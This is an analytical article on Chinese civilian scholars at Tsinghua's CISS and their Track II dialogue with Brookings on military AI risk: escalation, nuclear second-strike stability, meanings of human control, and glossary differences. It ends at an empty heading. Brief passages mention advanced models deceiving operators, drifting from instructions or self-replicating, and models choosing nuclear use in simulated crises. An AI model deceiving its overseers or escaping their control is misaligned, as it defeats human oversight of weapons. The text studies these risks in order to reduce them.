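# Chinese civilian scholars on military AI risk and the work of Tsinghua's CISS

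## Who the scholars are and how the CISS–Brookings dialogue works

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers study China's relations with other powers, and some of them write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in war, such as a weapon that strikes the wrong target or software that rushes commanders into an escalation neither side wanted. Since October 2019, CISS has held a regular unofficial dialogue on these dangers with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Chinese participants publish much of their work in English, and they are the Chinese civilians whose work on the subject foreign readers are most likely to encounter.

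The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the military these scholars write about, calls its use of AI *intelligentization*. The term means building AI into weapons, command and operations, as the stage of modernization after mechanization and networked information systems. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found plans to use AI above all to strengthen the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and frequent attention to logistics. They call intelligentization a top priority of Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US commission, likewise described AI as central to China's plans for military power. In *Development, Application,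 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a CISS collection of five essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the target dates for these plans, which apply to the whole force and not to AI alone. The PLA is to be "basically modernized" by 2035 and a world-class military by the middle of the century. Qi does not name a rival, but Wang and colleagues describe the most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century.

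### CISS and its ties to the state

CISS dates its founding to 7 November 2018. One of its two stated objectives is to follow changes in the world and offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. In its mission statement, CISS describes itself as a center that "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". CISS lists Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee, as director of its management committee. All Chinese public universities have a Party committee. According to CISS's *Support Us*, the center relies mainly on donations and also invites commissioned research on subjects that include great-power relations and technology.

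Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, came to AI from diplomacy. According to the biography printed with one of her essays, she had been vice minister of foreign affairs, ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In the essay, she recalls discussing AI with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in November 2019, a month after the first meeting with Brookings. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, now directs the center. Fu still represents it abroad, and in October 2026 she led the Chinese delegation to a conference on the Arctic in Reykjavík, according to CISS's *Events*.

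CISS scholars routinely deal with serving officials. In June 2026 a CISS delegation went to Geneva for United Nations consultations on military AI. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, briefed the delegation on the Chinese position and encouraged its members to keep taking part in international policy discussions. At the consultations Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, explained China's understanding of the key concepts. CISS (2026) reports that she drew on Chinese policy documents and official positions.

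### The authors

Xiao has taken part in the dialogue since the first round and has done more than anyone else on the Chinese side to explain it in public. Besides her post at CISS, she runs Tsinghua's office of international affairs and is vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance. Her CISS colleagues Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting write regularly on the same questions. Sun works on relations between China and the United States, including what the two countries might agree on about AI and nuclear weapons. Dong works on technology and nontraditional security, meaning threats other than interstate war, and joined the dialogue in September 2023 through its working group on terminology.

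Other regular participants work elsewhere. Qi Haotian, who wrote the essay on military applications in the 2026 collection, is an associate professor at Peking University and deputy director of its Center for International Security and Peace Studies. Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at Fudan University's Institute for Global Public Policy in Shanghai. Lu Chuanying, who specializes in cyberspace governance, is a professor at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, and a non-resident fellow of CISS. At the start of 2025, Lu still worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank. Xiao has put the total number of Chinese experts involved at nearly 30. Not all of them attend every round, but they contribute in other ways and meet among themselves to discuss new developments in military technology.

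The term "civilian" fits this group only loosely. In the 2026 collection, Sun includes retired military officers among the people who should carry on such talks. The delegation to Geneva included Zhang Ling, a former associate professor at the National Defense University, and the center's advisers include Yao Yunzhu of the China Association of Military Science. Scholars from PLA institutions also attend the center's seminars. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists the PLA's National Defense University among the institutions at a May meeting on frontier AI and cooperation with the United States, and researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences attended another on military AI that July. The American team isn't purely civilian either. John Allen, who led it at the start, is a retired four-star Marine general, and Colin Kahl, who has led it more recently, was under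 secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration.

### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between experts and former officials, and nothing they agree on binds anyone. R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, explained the appeal of Track II in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with his teammate Ryan Hass. He said that because governments have "total deniability" about the results, the experts can try out ideas that no official could propose, and governments can then take them up or drop them. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. Hass acknowledged meeting skepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it. Edelman said a mutual interest in avoiding an unintended war keeps the talks going, and neither man claimed that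 the two countries trust each other on AI.

The dialogue is unofficial, but it has contact with government. Xiao and Zhu (2024) report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The dialogue's influence on policy is harder to establish. Kahl has pointed out that the two teams agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Presidents Biden and Xi later endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. The dialogue may have influenced them, but the governments could have reached so basic a principle on their own.

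In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several members of the two teams described their methods for getting past prepared positions. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, gave much of the credit to privacy and to time for side conversations and dinners. Before the early rounds, each team also circulated memos on how it understood the topics. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If each side believes that the other has not noticed these failures and is rushing ahead without safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners too. Seeing in writing that the other side understands the failures weakens that reason.

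The dialogue then moved on to crisis games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution in California, began with short hypothetical cases, including the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon. The American and Chinese teams each wrote some of the cases, and Schneider found that a team's choice of case showed what it feared most. Later the participants played full games in person, in mixed teams. Schneider made sure that players could not tell from the script whether China or the United States had caused the accident, so that they would work on the accident instead of defending their own country. However, a game about a danger that both sides want to avoid gives little indication of how either would behave where their interests conflict.

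### The rounds since 2019

The idea of a dialogue dates to July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference, and included a session on AI. According to Xiao, people from Brookings then asked Fu whether the two institutions could talk about AI and national security. Meserole recalled that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than expected. Meserole also recalled talk of an arms race in both capitals but very little communication between them. The founders chose a bilateral format because they believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had first taken shape between two superpowers and then extended to other countries, and they hoped the same would happen with AI.

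The first round was in Beijing in October 2019 and the second in Munich in February 2020. The third, on 26 and 27 October 2020, was held online because of the pandemic. By then, according to CISS (2020), the members were preparing in groups and exchanging findings before they met. The participants kept all of this confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, published a pair of essays on the dangers of AI-enabled weapons and possible limits on them. They named four organizers: CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy founded by Andrew Forrest. Hass and Kahl (2024) explain in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the last two funded the dialogue.

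The meetings continued as relations between the two countries worsened, taking place twice a year according to Xiao and Zhu. CISS reported that more than 20 people joined the fifth round, held online in October 2021. At the seventh round, the two teams set up a working group on terminology because they kept finding that they used the same words in different senses. The group first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to CISS (2023), and its first glossary came out a year later.

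The tenth round took place in Bali on 16 and 17 June 2024, a month after the first official US–China talks on AI, which Hass later called "shambolic" and blamed on poor preparation. In Bali the experts urged the two governments to focus on topics of concern to both and to bring in more technical specialists. They also went through 23 terms, played one of Schneider's crisis simulations, and heard from Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic on the prospects of AI firms (CISS 2024). The eleventh round, in Venice on 7 October 2024, covered disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including in armed conflict (CISS 2024).

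For the twelfth round, the teams returned to Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. They put forward 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them. This work was the basis for CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The thirteenth round was in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. In its notice of the meeting, CISS (2025) lists a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons that built on the Lima statement. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. Much of it concerned "loss of control", roughly the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. CISS (2026) also mentions misuse by non-state actors and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security, and reports that CISS held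 the fifth round of a separate dialogue with European experts in Munich the day before.

The two teams had held 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026. They met again that month, on 17 June in Geneva, for what CISS called an intersessional meeting. In late September, CISS researchers visited New York during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, on a trip focused on global AI governance and US–China cooperation. They took part in further talks with Brookings there, which CISS did not number as a round.

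The dialogue's agenda has widened considerably over seven years. The early rounds focused on weapons, covering which targets to rule out, how much human oversight to require, and what data to train on. In recent rounds, participants have spent more time on dangers that don't come from militaries, such as terrorists with AI tools. Xiao said at the 2025 webinar that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that geopolitical tension had limited its progress and new sanctions made meetings harder to hold. The agenda may have widened partly because of that tension, since shared dangers are easier to discuss than either side's weapons. It has also changed with the technology, which is very different from what it was in 2019.

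Officials have meanwhile started talking again. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In November, Brookings held an online discussion of that dialogue and a new channel for reporting emergencies, titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* Before the 2024 talks, Xiao and Zhu had argued that governments would find it easier to put general AI governance on the agenda than military AI, so they wanted unofficial talks on military AI to continue even after official talks began.

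## How these scholars describe the risks and the PLA's use of AI

### Fu Ying's case for managing the danger

Fu thinks countries would do better to apply existing international law to AI weapons and work together to prevent the worst outcomes than to seek a ban. In the pair of essays that she and Allen published in December 2020, she wrote that militarization was "all but inevitable" given how fast AI was developing. She expected a worldwide ban on weapons that identify and kill people autonomously to be hard to agree on, and any negotiations to be slow.

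Fu named three dangers. The first is that attackers may be unable to contain their strikes. AI weapons should distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians, and Fu doubted that existing AI could do this. A strike that hits more than its target may also escalate the conflict. The second is that training data may be biased, or that another country might contaminate them on purpose. A reconnaissance system trained on such data could report a threat that isn't there, and leaders might deploy forces in response. The third is the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together, which Fu called "the ultimate challenge". Machines lack intuition, common sense and a sense of responsibility, and people often can't see how a system reached its answer. If commanders act on a bad answer in battle, a local mistake may become an international crisis.

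Her argument depends on a ban being unachievable, and other Chinese scholars have agreed that it is. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"), reviewed the rival proposals, including a total ban, and expected none to prevail in the short term. A supporter of a ban could reply that militarization is inevitable only because governments keep choosing it. The Chinese government describes militarization much as Fu does. Ambassador Shen told the UN consultations in June 2026 that military use of AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

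AI is far more capable now than when Fu wrote, but doubts about its reliability persist. In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang (2026) argued that large language models were still too unpredictable and insecure for lethal autonomous weapons. He was commenting on a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government told agencies to phase out the company's products.

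Fu has always tied these technical dangers to the state of relations between China and the United States. In a 2019 speech, published as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum") (Fu, 2020), she said the two countries first had to decide whether to coordinate or confront each other. She said the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some restraints only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether it would take an even bigger crisis this time. By 2025 she was treating the rivalry itself as a safety problem. At a summit in Paris, she listed "geopolitical interference" as a third level of concern, after the risks from using AI and from developing it (Fu, 2025, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*).

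Fu returned to the subject in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay for the journal *Horizons* written no earlier than September 2025. She takes most of her account of military risk from *The Age of AI*, a book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The essay adds two points to her 2020 list. The first is that nuclear weapons leave physical traces that inspectors can look for, but people can develop AI programs on almost any networked computer. The second is that people who have seen the suffering of war may turn against it, while a machine goes on pursuing the best result within its rules.

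The essay's criticism of American policy is Fu's own. She accuses the US administration of imposing restrictions "designed to impede China's technological development" and of showing little willingness to discuss international rules for AI. She describes China's approach as responsible and lists many Chinese initiatives as support. The comparison is one-sided because she doesn't discuss the national security grounds Washington gives for the restrictions or ask whether China's own military programs have contributed to the mistrust.

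### Qi Haotian's three levels

Qi sorts the risks by the scale of military activity. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), the China-US Focus version of his essay in the 2026 CISS collection, starts with the tactical level, meaning individual weapons and small engagements. China and the United States already use AI widely at this level to process intelligence faster, make drones more autonomous and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing. Qi considers the scope of these applications relatively limited, though he accepts that an accident could still escalate.

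The next level is the theater, a region of operations such as the western Pacific. AI can combine intelligence from several services and help a commander direct forces across air, sea, space and cyberspace. This speeds up both sides' actions. Qi warns that events could move too fast for human commanders, or that the technology could "seduce" them, so that an isolated incident grows into a confrontation before anyone stops it.

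Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US AI-enabled armaments on China–US strategic stability"), describe how this might happen even with a person formally in charge. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University project that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Commanders under such time pressure are likely to rely on the machine, and people in general tend to accept a system's output without checking it. Ding and Jiang point to Lavender, a system Israel used to select targets in Gaza, whose operators reported adding almost nothing beyond their approval.

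Another problem is misreading the other side. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Writing about disinformation in the same collection, Dong observes that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear.

At the strategic level, Qi is concerned with *second-strike* forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and allow a country to retaliate. As long as both sides have them, neither gains by striking first. AI could weaken this balance in the following way:

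1. AI sifts satellite images, signals and other data, and helps the stronger side find missiles and submarines that the weaker side keeps hidden.
2. Faster and more precise weapons then let the stronger side destroy more of what it finds.
3. The stronger side becomes more tempted to strike first, because it might escape retaliation.
4. The weaker side fears losing its weapons and faces pressure to "use it or lose it".
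5. In a crisis, each side knows that the other has a reason to move early, so even a false alarm could start a war.

Ding and Jiang add missile defense to this chain. Defenses might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so the balance can fail even if the stronger side cannot find every missile. Suppose the weaker side has 100 missiles and its rival can destroy 60 in a first strike. The remaining 40 are enough to deter an attack. If AI helps the rival destroy 95, missile defenses might stop the remaining five.

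Qi doesn't name the two sides in this chain and says the weaker one would face the dilemma "in theory". Ding and Jiang identify them as the United States and China, and warn that American AI could expose China's missile bases and submarines, creating the danger of an American first strike. If China faced the "use it or lose it" dilemma and chose to use its nuclear weapons, it would break its pledge never to use them first, which may be one reason Qi keeps the point abstract. In the CISS version of his essay, he adds that no-first-use principles are needed to keep the balance stable.

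The first step in this argument is the weakest. Ding and Jiang mention a University of Missouri team that trained an algorithm to find suspected Chinese air-defense sites in satellite images, but finding a prepared site in a photograph is much easier than tracking a mobile launcher or a submarine for days. They also cite reports of American drones that drop sensors to follow mobile missiles, but they don't show that the United States could follow enough missiles at once to risk an attack.

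Some Chinese scholars reject the conclusion. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argued that AI strengthens the conventional forces of the great powers without affecting the stability that nuclear deterrence provides. They saw AI as a tool for processing data under explicit rules, and expected it to help preserve a fragile balance between the powers and to make forces decentralized and harder to destroy. Whether they or Qi are right depends largely on whether AI helps more with finding forces or with hiding them, which none of these scholars has the classified data to settle.

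Qi's second strategic risk is that leaders in a nuclear crisis might rely on AI advice that rests on bad data or that an enemy has manipulated. Ding and Jiang explain that such advice could be poor because there is very little data on nuclear crises to train a system with, and because an enemy could feed it false radar signals. Qi emphasizes that AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines, well before anyone considers a launch. A promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as the one Xi and Biden made, therefore doesn't address much of the problem. This seems the most useful point in his essay because it holds even if AI never finds hidden missiles.

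### Entangled systems

Jiang describes how a crisis could spread between military, civilian and nuclear systems that share satellites or networks. An attack on one may damage another, or look like an attack on it, a problem he calls *entanglement*. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang 2025), a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear risks, begins with space. Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite network, serves civilians but can also provide communications and intelligence in a war. Jiang says it plans to launch 40,000 satellites, compared with fewer than 1,000 Chinese satellites in orbit. He fears that the United States could equip Starlink with interceptors, lasers or jammers as part of its Golden Dome missile-defense project. Jamming is reversible and hard to trace, so a country might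 use it to probe an opponent in a crisis, and the opponent might mistake it for the start of a war.

Satellite internet connects space to cyberspace. Hackers who break into a satellite or a ground station might reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. A country that loses part of its NC3 can't easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing a nuclear attack. Jiang says Chinese strategists particularly worry about "left-of-launch" operations, American plans to disable missiles before launch.

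AI makes all of this harder to judge. It can help NC3 react faster and withstand damage, but it also floods decision-makers with information and gives attackers a new target, since they can poison its data. Jiang adds that advanced models may deceive their operators or drift from their instructions. He cites a King's College London study in which AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This result is a reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but it can't show what officers would do with a model's advice.

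Jiang also reports Beijing's view that "the unilateralism of specific countries", rather than the technologies themselves, makes the world more dangerous. His own analysis partly contradicts this, because opaque algorithms and poisoned data could mislead a cautious government as easily as an aggressive one. Still, almost all his examples of military threats are American. He reports hacking accusations from both sides but doesn't discuss what Chinese satellites or cyber units could do to American NC3.

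### A security dilemma or a contest for advantage

Xiao and Qi explain the AI race differently. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls it a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up less secure. Xiao argues that the conditions for this exist in AI because no binding treaty governs the technology, neither country is sure what the other intends, and each acts on its fears.

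Most of Xiao's evidence concerns trade and technology policy. She cites American export controls, investment screening and an AI Action Plan that includes the phrase "winning the AI race", and writes that China sees these as attempts to contain it. Containment doesn't fit easily into a security dilemma, in which fear and uncertainty create danger even if neither side means harm. Xiao avoids a contradiction by describing how American actions look "from China's perspective". Fu directly accuses the United States of containment, so the problem she describes is closer to a hostile policy than to a misunderstanding.

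Qi thinks the situation is worse than a security dilemma. He writes that both countries hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favor, not merely to preserve the status quo. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

If Xiao is right, the two countries could slow the race by making their intentions clearer. Qi's explanation implies that some of their fears are accurate and that more openness might confirm them. In that case, the countries could still work to prevent accidents but would have little reason to expect the race to end. Qi himself writes that recognizing common risks is not enough to break the cycle of suspicion. Openness is hard to achieve in any case. Ding and Jiang point out that inspectors are used to checking missiles and nuclear sites, while military AI is mostly software that can be stored on ordinary computers and change within weeks.

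The evidence fits Qi's account better. American policy openly aims to keep a military lead, and the PLA writings that Wang and colleagues surveyed describe a goal of matching or exceeding the US military. But a state may also seek superiority out of fear, because it seems the safest position, so the two motives are hard to separate. Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), combined them, arguing that intelligent weapons are a new driver of power struggles, deepen the security dilemma, and make an arms race unavoidable.

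### How the PLA appears in these texts

The English-language essays contain little about the PLA. Fu does not mention it in her 2020 or *Horizons* essays. Xiao's 2025 essay doesn't either, though it refers to China's "rapid economic and military rise". Qi is more open, acknowledging intelligentization as national policy and giving Xi's target dates, but then writes mainly about what "both sides" are doing. He doesn't describe any Chinese programs or weapons, or any American weapons.

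Ding and Jiang go much further in Chinese. They devote several pages to American programs, including Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze surveillance video, and the B-21 bomber. Then they turn to China's response, naming the DF-41 intercontinental missile and the DF-17 hypersonic missile and reporting Chinese advances in drones, electronic warfare, directed-energy weapons and submarine hunting. They present all of these as countermeasures that American policy has forced on China. They also urge China to improve its ability to fight with AI, through better chips, algorithms, early-warning systems and coordinated drones. Jiang names none of these weapons in his English brief, where he concentrates on ways to reduce risk.

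Ding and Jiang judge the same technology differently depending on who has it. They argue that AI in American command systems hurries decisions and makes war more likely, but they expect AI in Chinese systems to give leaders more time and reduce mistakes. A reasonable argument for this distinction is that if China is weaker and will not strike first, a more secure Chinese deterrent removes the temptation to attack it. But that argument doesn't cover some of the new capabilities, which they say are meant to weaken an opponent's nuclear forces. By their own theory, threatening those forces makes a crisis less stable.

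Chinese authors also discuss military AI by reference to the United States when they write for one another. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, published in *International Affairs* in 2025, examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, written mainly by officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. In these articles the United States is a benchmark, a source of anxiety and a model to copy. This admiration is largely missing from the CISS essays, which present American programs mostly as a danger or as part of a problem the two countries share.

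These scholars may give little detail about the PLA's use of AI because they don't know what it has deployed, or because what they do know is too sensitive to publish, and not necessarily because they are being evasive. Jiang writes that scholars still have a limited understanding of how far any country's military has applied AI.

### Rules on each side

Qi argues that both countries have tried to restrain the riskiest uses of military AI. For the United States, he cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a binding internal rule. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Qi calls China's efforts similar but "somewhat more explicitly regulatory".

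The Chinese documents he lists do not support that description. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China asks all countries, and major powers especially, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. He also lists China's position paper on military AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, the envoy who presented it at a UN weapons conference said China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". In both documents, China tells other governments how it thinks states should behave, but neither specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon before the PLA builds or deploys it.

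The closest American equivalent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Qi also cites. It too is a diplomatic text with broad principles, and comparing it with the Chinese papers would support his view that the two countries' positions are close in spirit. But he offers no Chinese counterpart to the directive. Fu's longer list of Chinese rules in *Horizons* covers matters such as generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and the labeling of synthetic content. The PLA may well have internal rules that neither Qi nor Fu mentions. Secret rules could still prevent accidents, but they would do little to reassure anyone abroad.

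The directive also has limits, because the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the department's judgment and the department can rewrite its own rules. The dispute with Anthropic also showed that the US government would not accept a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons. In a CISS report, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global governance of AI security"), the Chinese scholars Zhu and Su (2023) also objected to Western rule-making, accusing the United States and Europe of using nonbinding "soft rules" to build their own advantage. That charge is easier to make against the declaration, which Washington wants other countries to endorse, than against a directive that restricts only the American military.

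## What they propose and where participants disagree

### The proposals of 2020

Fu did not expect countries to ban AI weapons, so the two teams began by looking for narrower limits. In the essays by Fu and Allen, Allen writes that the teams discussed whether some targets or regions should be off-limits to AI weapons, whether militaries should avoid training weapons on certain kinds of data, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, for example to make a system mistake a civilian target for a military one. Fu and Allen don't name any protected targets or forbidden data in the essays. The teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that developers as well as operators should be responsible for this.

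Fu also wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would ban all decision-support systems, since she argued in the same essay that machines have no sense of responsibility. Allen did not include this proposal among the points both teams affirmed.

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by autonomy, in five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu hoped the scale would clarify the human role at each level. The names resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars, where each level specifies what the driver must do, but Fu didn't specify the human's duties for weapons. A single grade can also be misleading because it doesn't show which task the machine performs. A reconnaissance drone that flies entirely by itself might rate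 higher than a gun that picks its own targets within an area a soldier points it at, though the gun is a greater danger to civilians.

Allen wanted agreement soon because most AI weapons were still immature, and he thought militaries would be reluctant to give them up later. Much of that opportunity has gone. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 2026) quotes China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as saying that AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The minister cited AI-directed strikes in the US–Israeli war with Iran.

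### The parallel glossaries

Any agreement on human control depends on what the United States and China mean by the term. Brookings (2024) published the American experts' definitions, and Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese experts' first set as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Neither glossary is official, but the Chinese working group included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

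The American experts define "meaningful human control" by three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively. The Chinese group points out that the phrase is not an official military term, and takes it to mean that people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

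Jiang wants a shared definition because he fears that both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. For example, an officer might launch a drone that circles over an area, then chooses and attacks an enemy radar on its own. If the officer knows the area and has trained on the weapon, this might satisfy the American definition, because the decision to use the weapon was informed. It would not satisfy the Chinese definition, because nobody confirms the target before the strike. An officer who approves targets on a screen, spending a few seconds on each, confirms every strike as the Chinese definition requires, but may not know enough to meet the American one.

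The gap is smaller in other entries. The Chinese group defines "controllability" to include people's ability to supervise, suspend or terminate what a system does, which goes well beyond confirming a strike.

The glossaries also differ on autonomous weapons. For the American experts, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it, even if an operator can still override it. The Chinese group uses a distinction from a 2022 Chinese government paper between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

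- It is lethal.
- Nobody controls it at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and expands its functions beyond what people predicted.

The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited. If so, a drone that hunts people on its own would be allowed to escape prohibition as long as it had an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five. Acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. A drone that is out of contact for most of its mission but can receive a recall signal near the end would fit neither category.

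"Loss of control" is a more recent addition. Li Qiang, a military law specialist at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). According to Li, people have lost control if a system does not operate as they intended, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American definition covers only cases where people cannot direct or oversee the system, whether because of deception, self-replication or something else.

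Suppose a patrol drone strays across a border because of a software fault but turns back when its operator recalls it. This is a loss of control under Li's definition but probably not under the American one. If the two governments had promised to report every loss of control, Beijing might expect a report that Washington saw no need to make. Li's definition also covers cases where terrorists learn from an AI model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The American definition does not mention such cases.

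Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. The choice of test could decide who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits a target nobody ordered it to hit. Its owner would have overall control of the weapon but could deny having effective control over that strike. Li doesn't choose between the tests. Applying them to weapons may hold governments to too low a standard, because a state builds and launches its own weapons, whereas an armed group makes its own decisions.

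### Sisson's model and the replies

Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposed a common way to analyze accidents and attacks in the 2025 exchange to which Xiao, Sun and Kahl also contributed. She divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** An AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not.
2. **Action.** The other country sees the system do something, such as attack a computer network.
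3. **Effect.** The action kills people or damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed country limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it uses AI systems of its own, they may also fail and make the crisis worse.

The harmed country sees the action and its effect but has to guess at what started them.

Sisson also asks which dangers governments should deal with first. They could multiply each event's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. She accepts that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities and doesn't claim that any of these methods is best. Sun would start with systems near deployment and monitor less mature ones that might suddenly become usable.

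Sun mainly argues that "human control" should mean different things for different systems. For nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, he wants a person either to approve each decision or to supervise and be able to step in. He thinks some reconnaissance and logistics systems could eventually run without constant human control, if people can check afterwards what the systems did. He also wants governments to be able to show that the control is real, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval. He suggests recording cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what people expected, but doesn't say whether a rival would be allowed to see the records.

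Kahl explains why a rival would struggle to verify human control. The same AI software may run on both military and civilian networks, and an observer usually can't tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. Inspectors would need access to the system, which could reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Kahl therefore favors "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even without a verifiable treaty. The two countries could agree on categories of failures, exchange their principles for testing systems, and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. They could also promise that a person will authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighters intercept the other's aircraft.

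Xiao doubts that such measures can achieve much while the two countries remain in a security dilemma, and calls rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward. Sun expects technical agreements to remain fragile without political trust. Kahl counters that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite their hostility.

That example supports Kahl less than it seems to, because the superpowers could make agreements without much trust partly by counting each other's missiles. If AI is as hard to verify as Kahl argues, each side has to rely more on the other's word, which supports Xiao. But waiting for trust would rule out the modest exchanges that might build it. Xiao seems to recognize this, since she recommends starting with an academic discussion of risks like the one Sisson proposes, so in practice she and Kahl would start in much the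 same place.

Sun and Xiao differ more in what they mean by a "red line." Sun uses the term for military uses of AI that the major powers would agree to prohibit. Xiao uses it for sensitive areas in which the two countries can't cooperate, and she wants them to stop expanding those areas. She is probably objecting to American technology restrictions, which she criticizes in the same essay. Both scholars could therefore agree to a proposal for "clear red lines" while understanding it differently.

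### What to rule out in nuclear command

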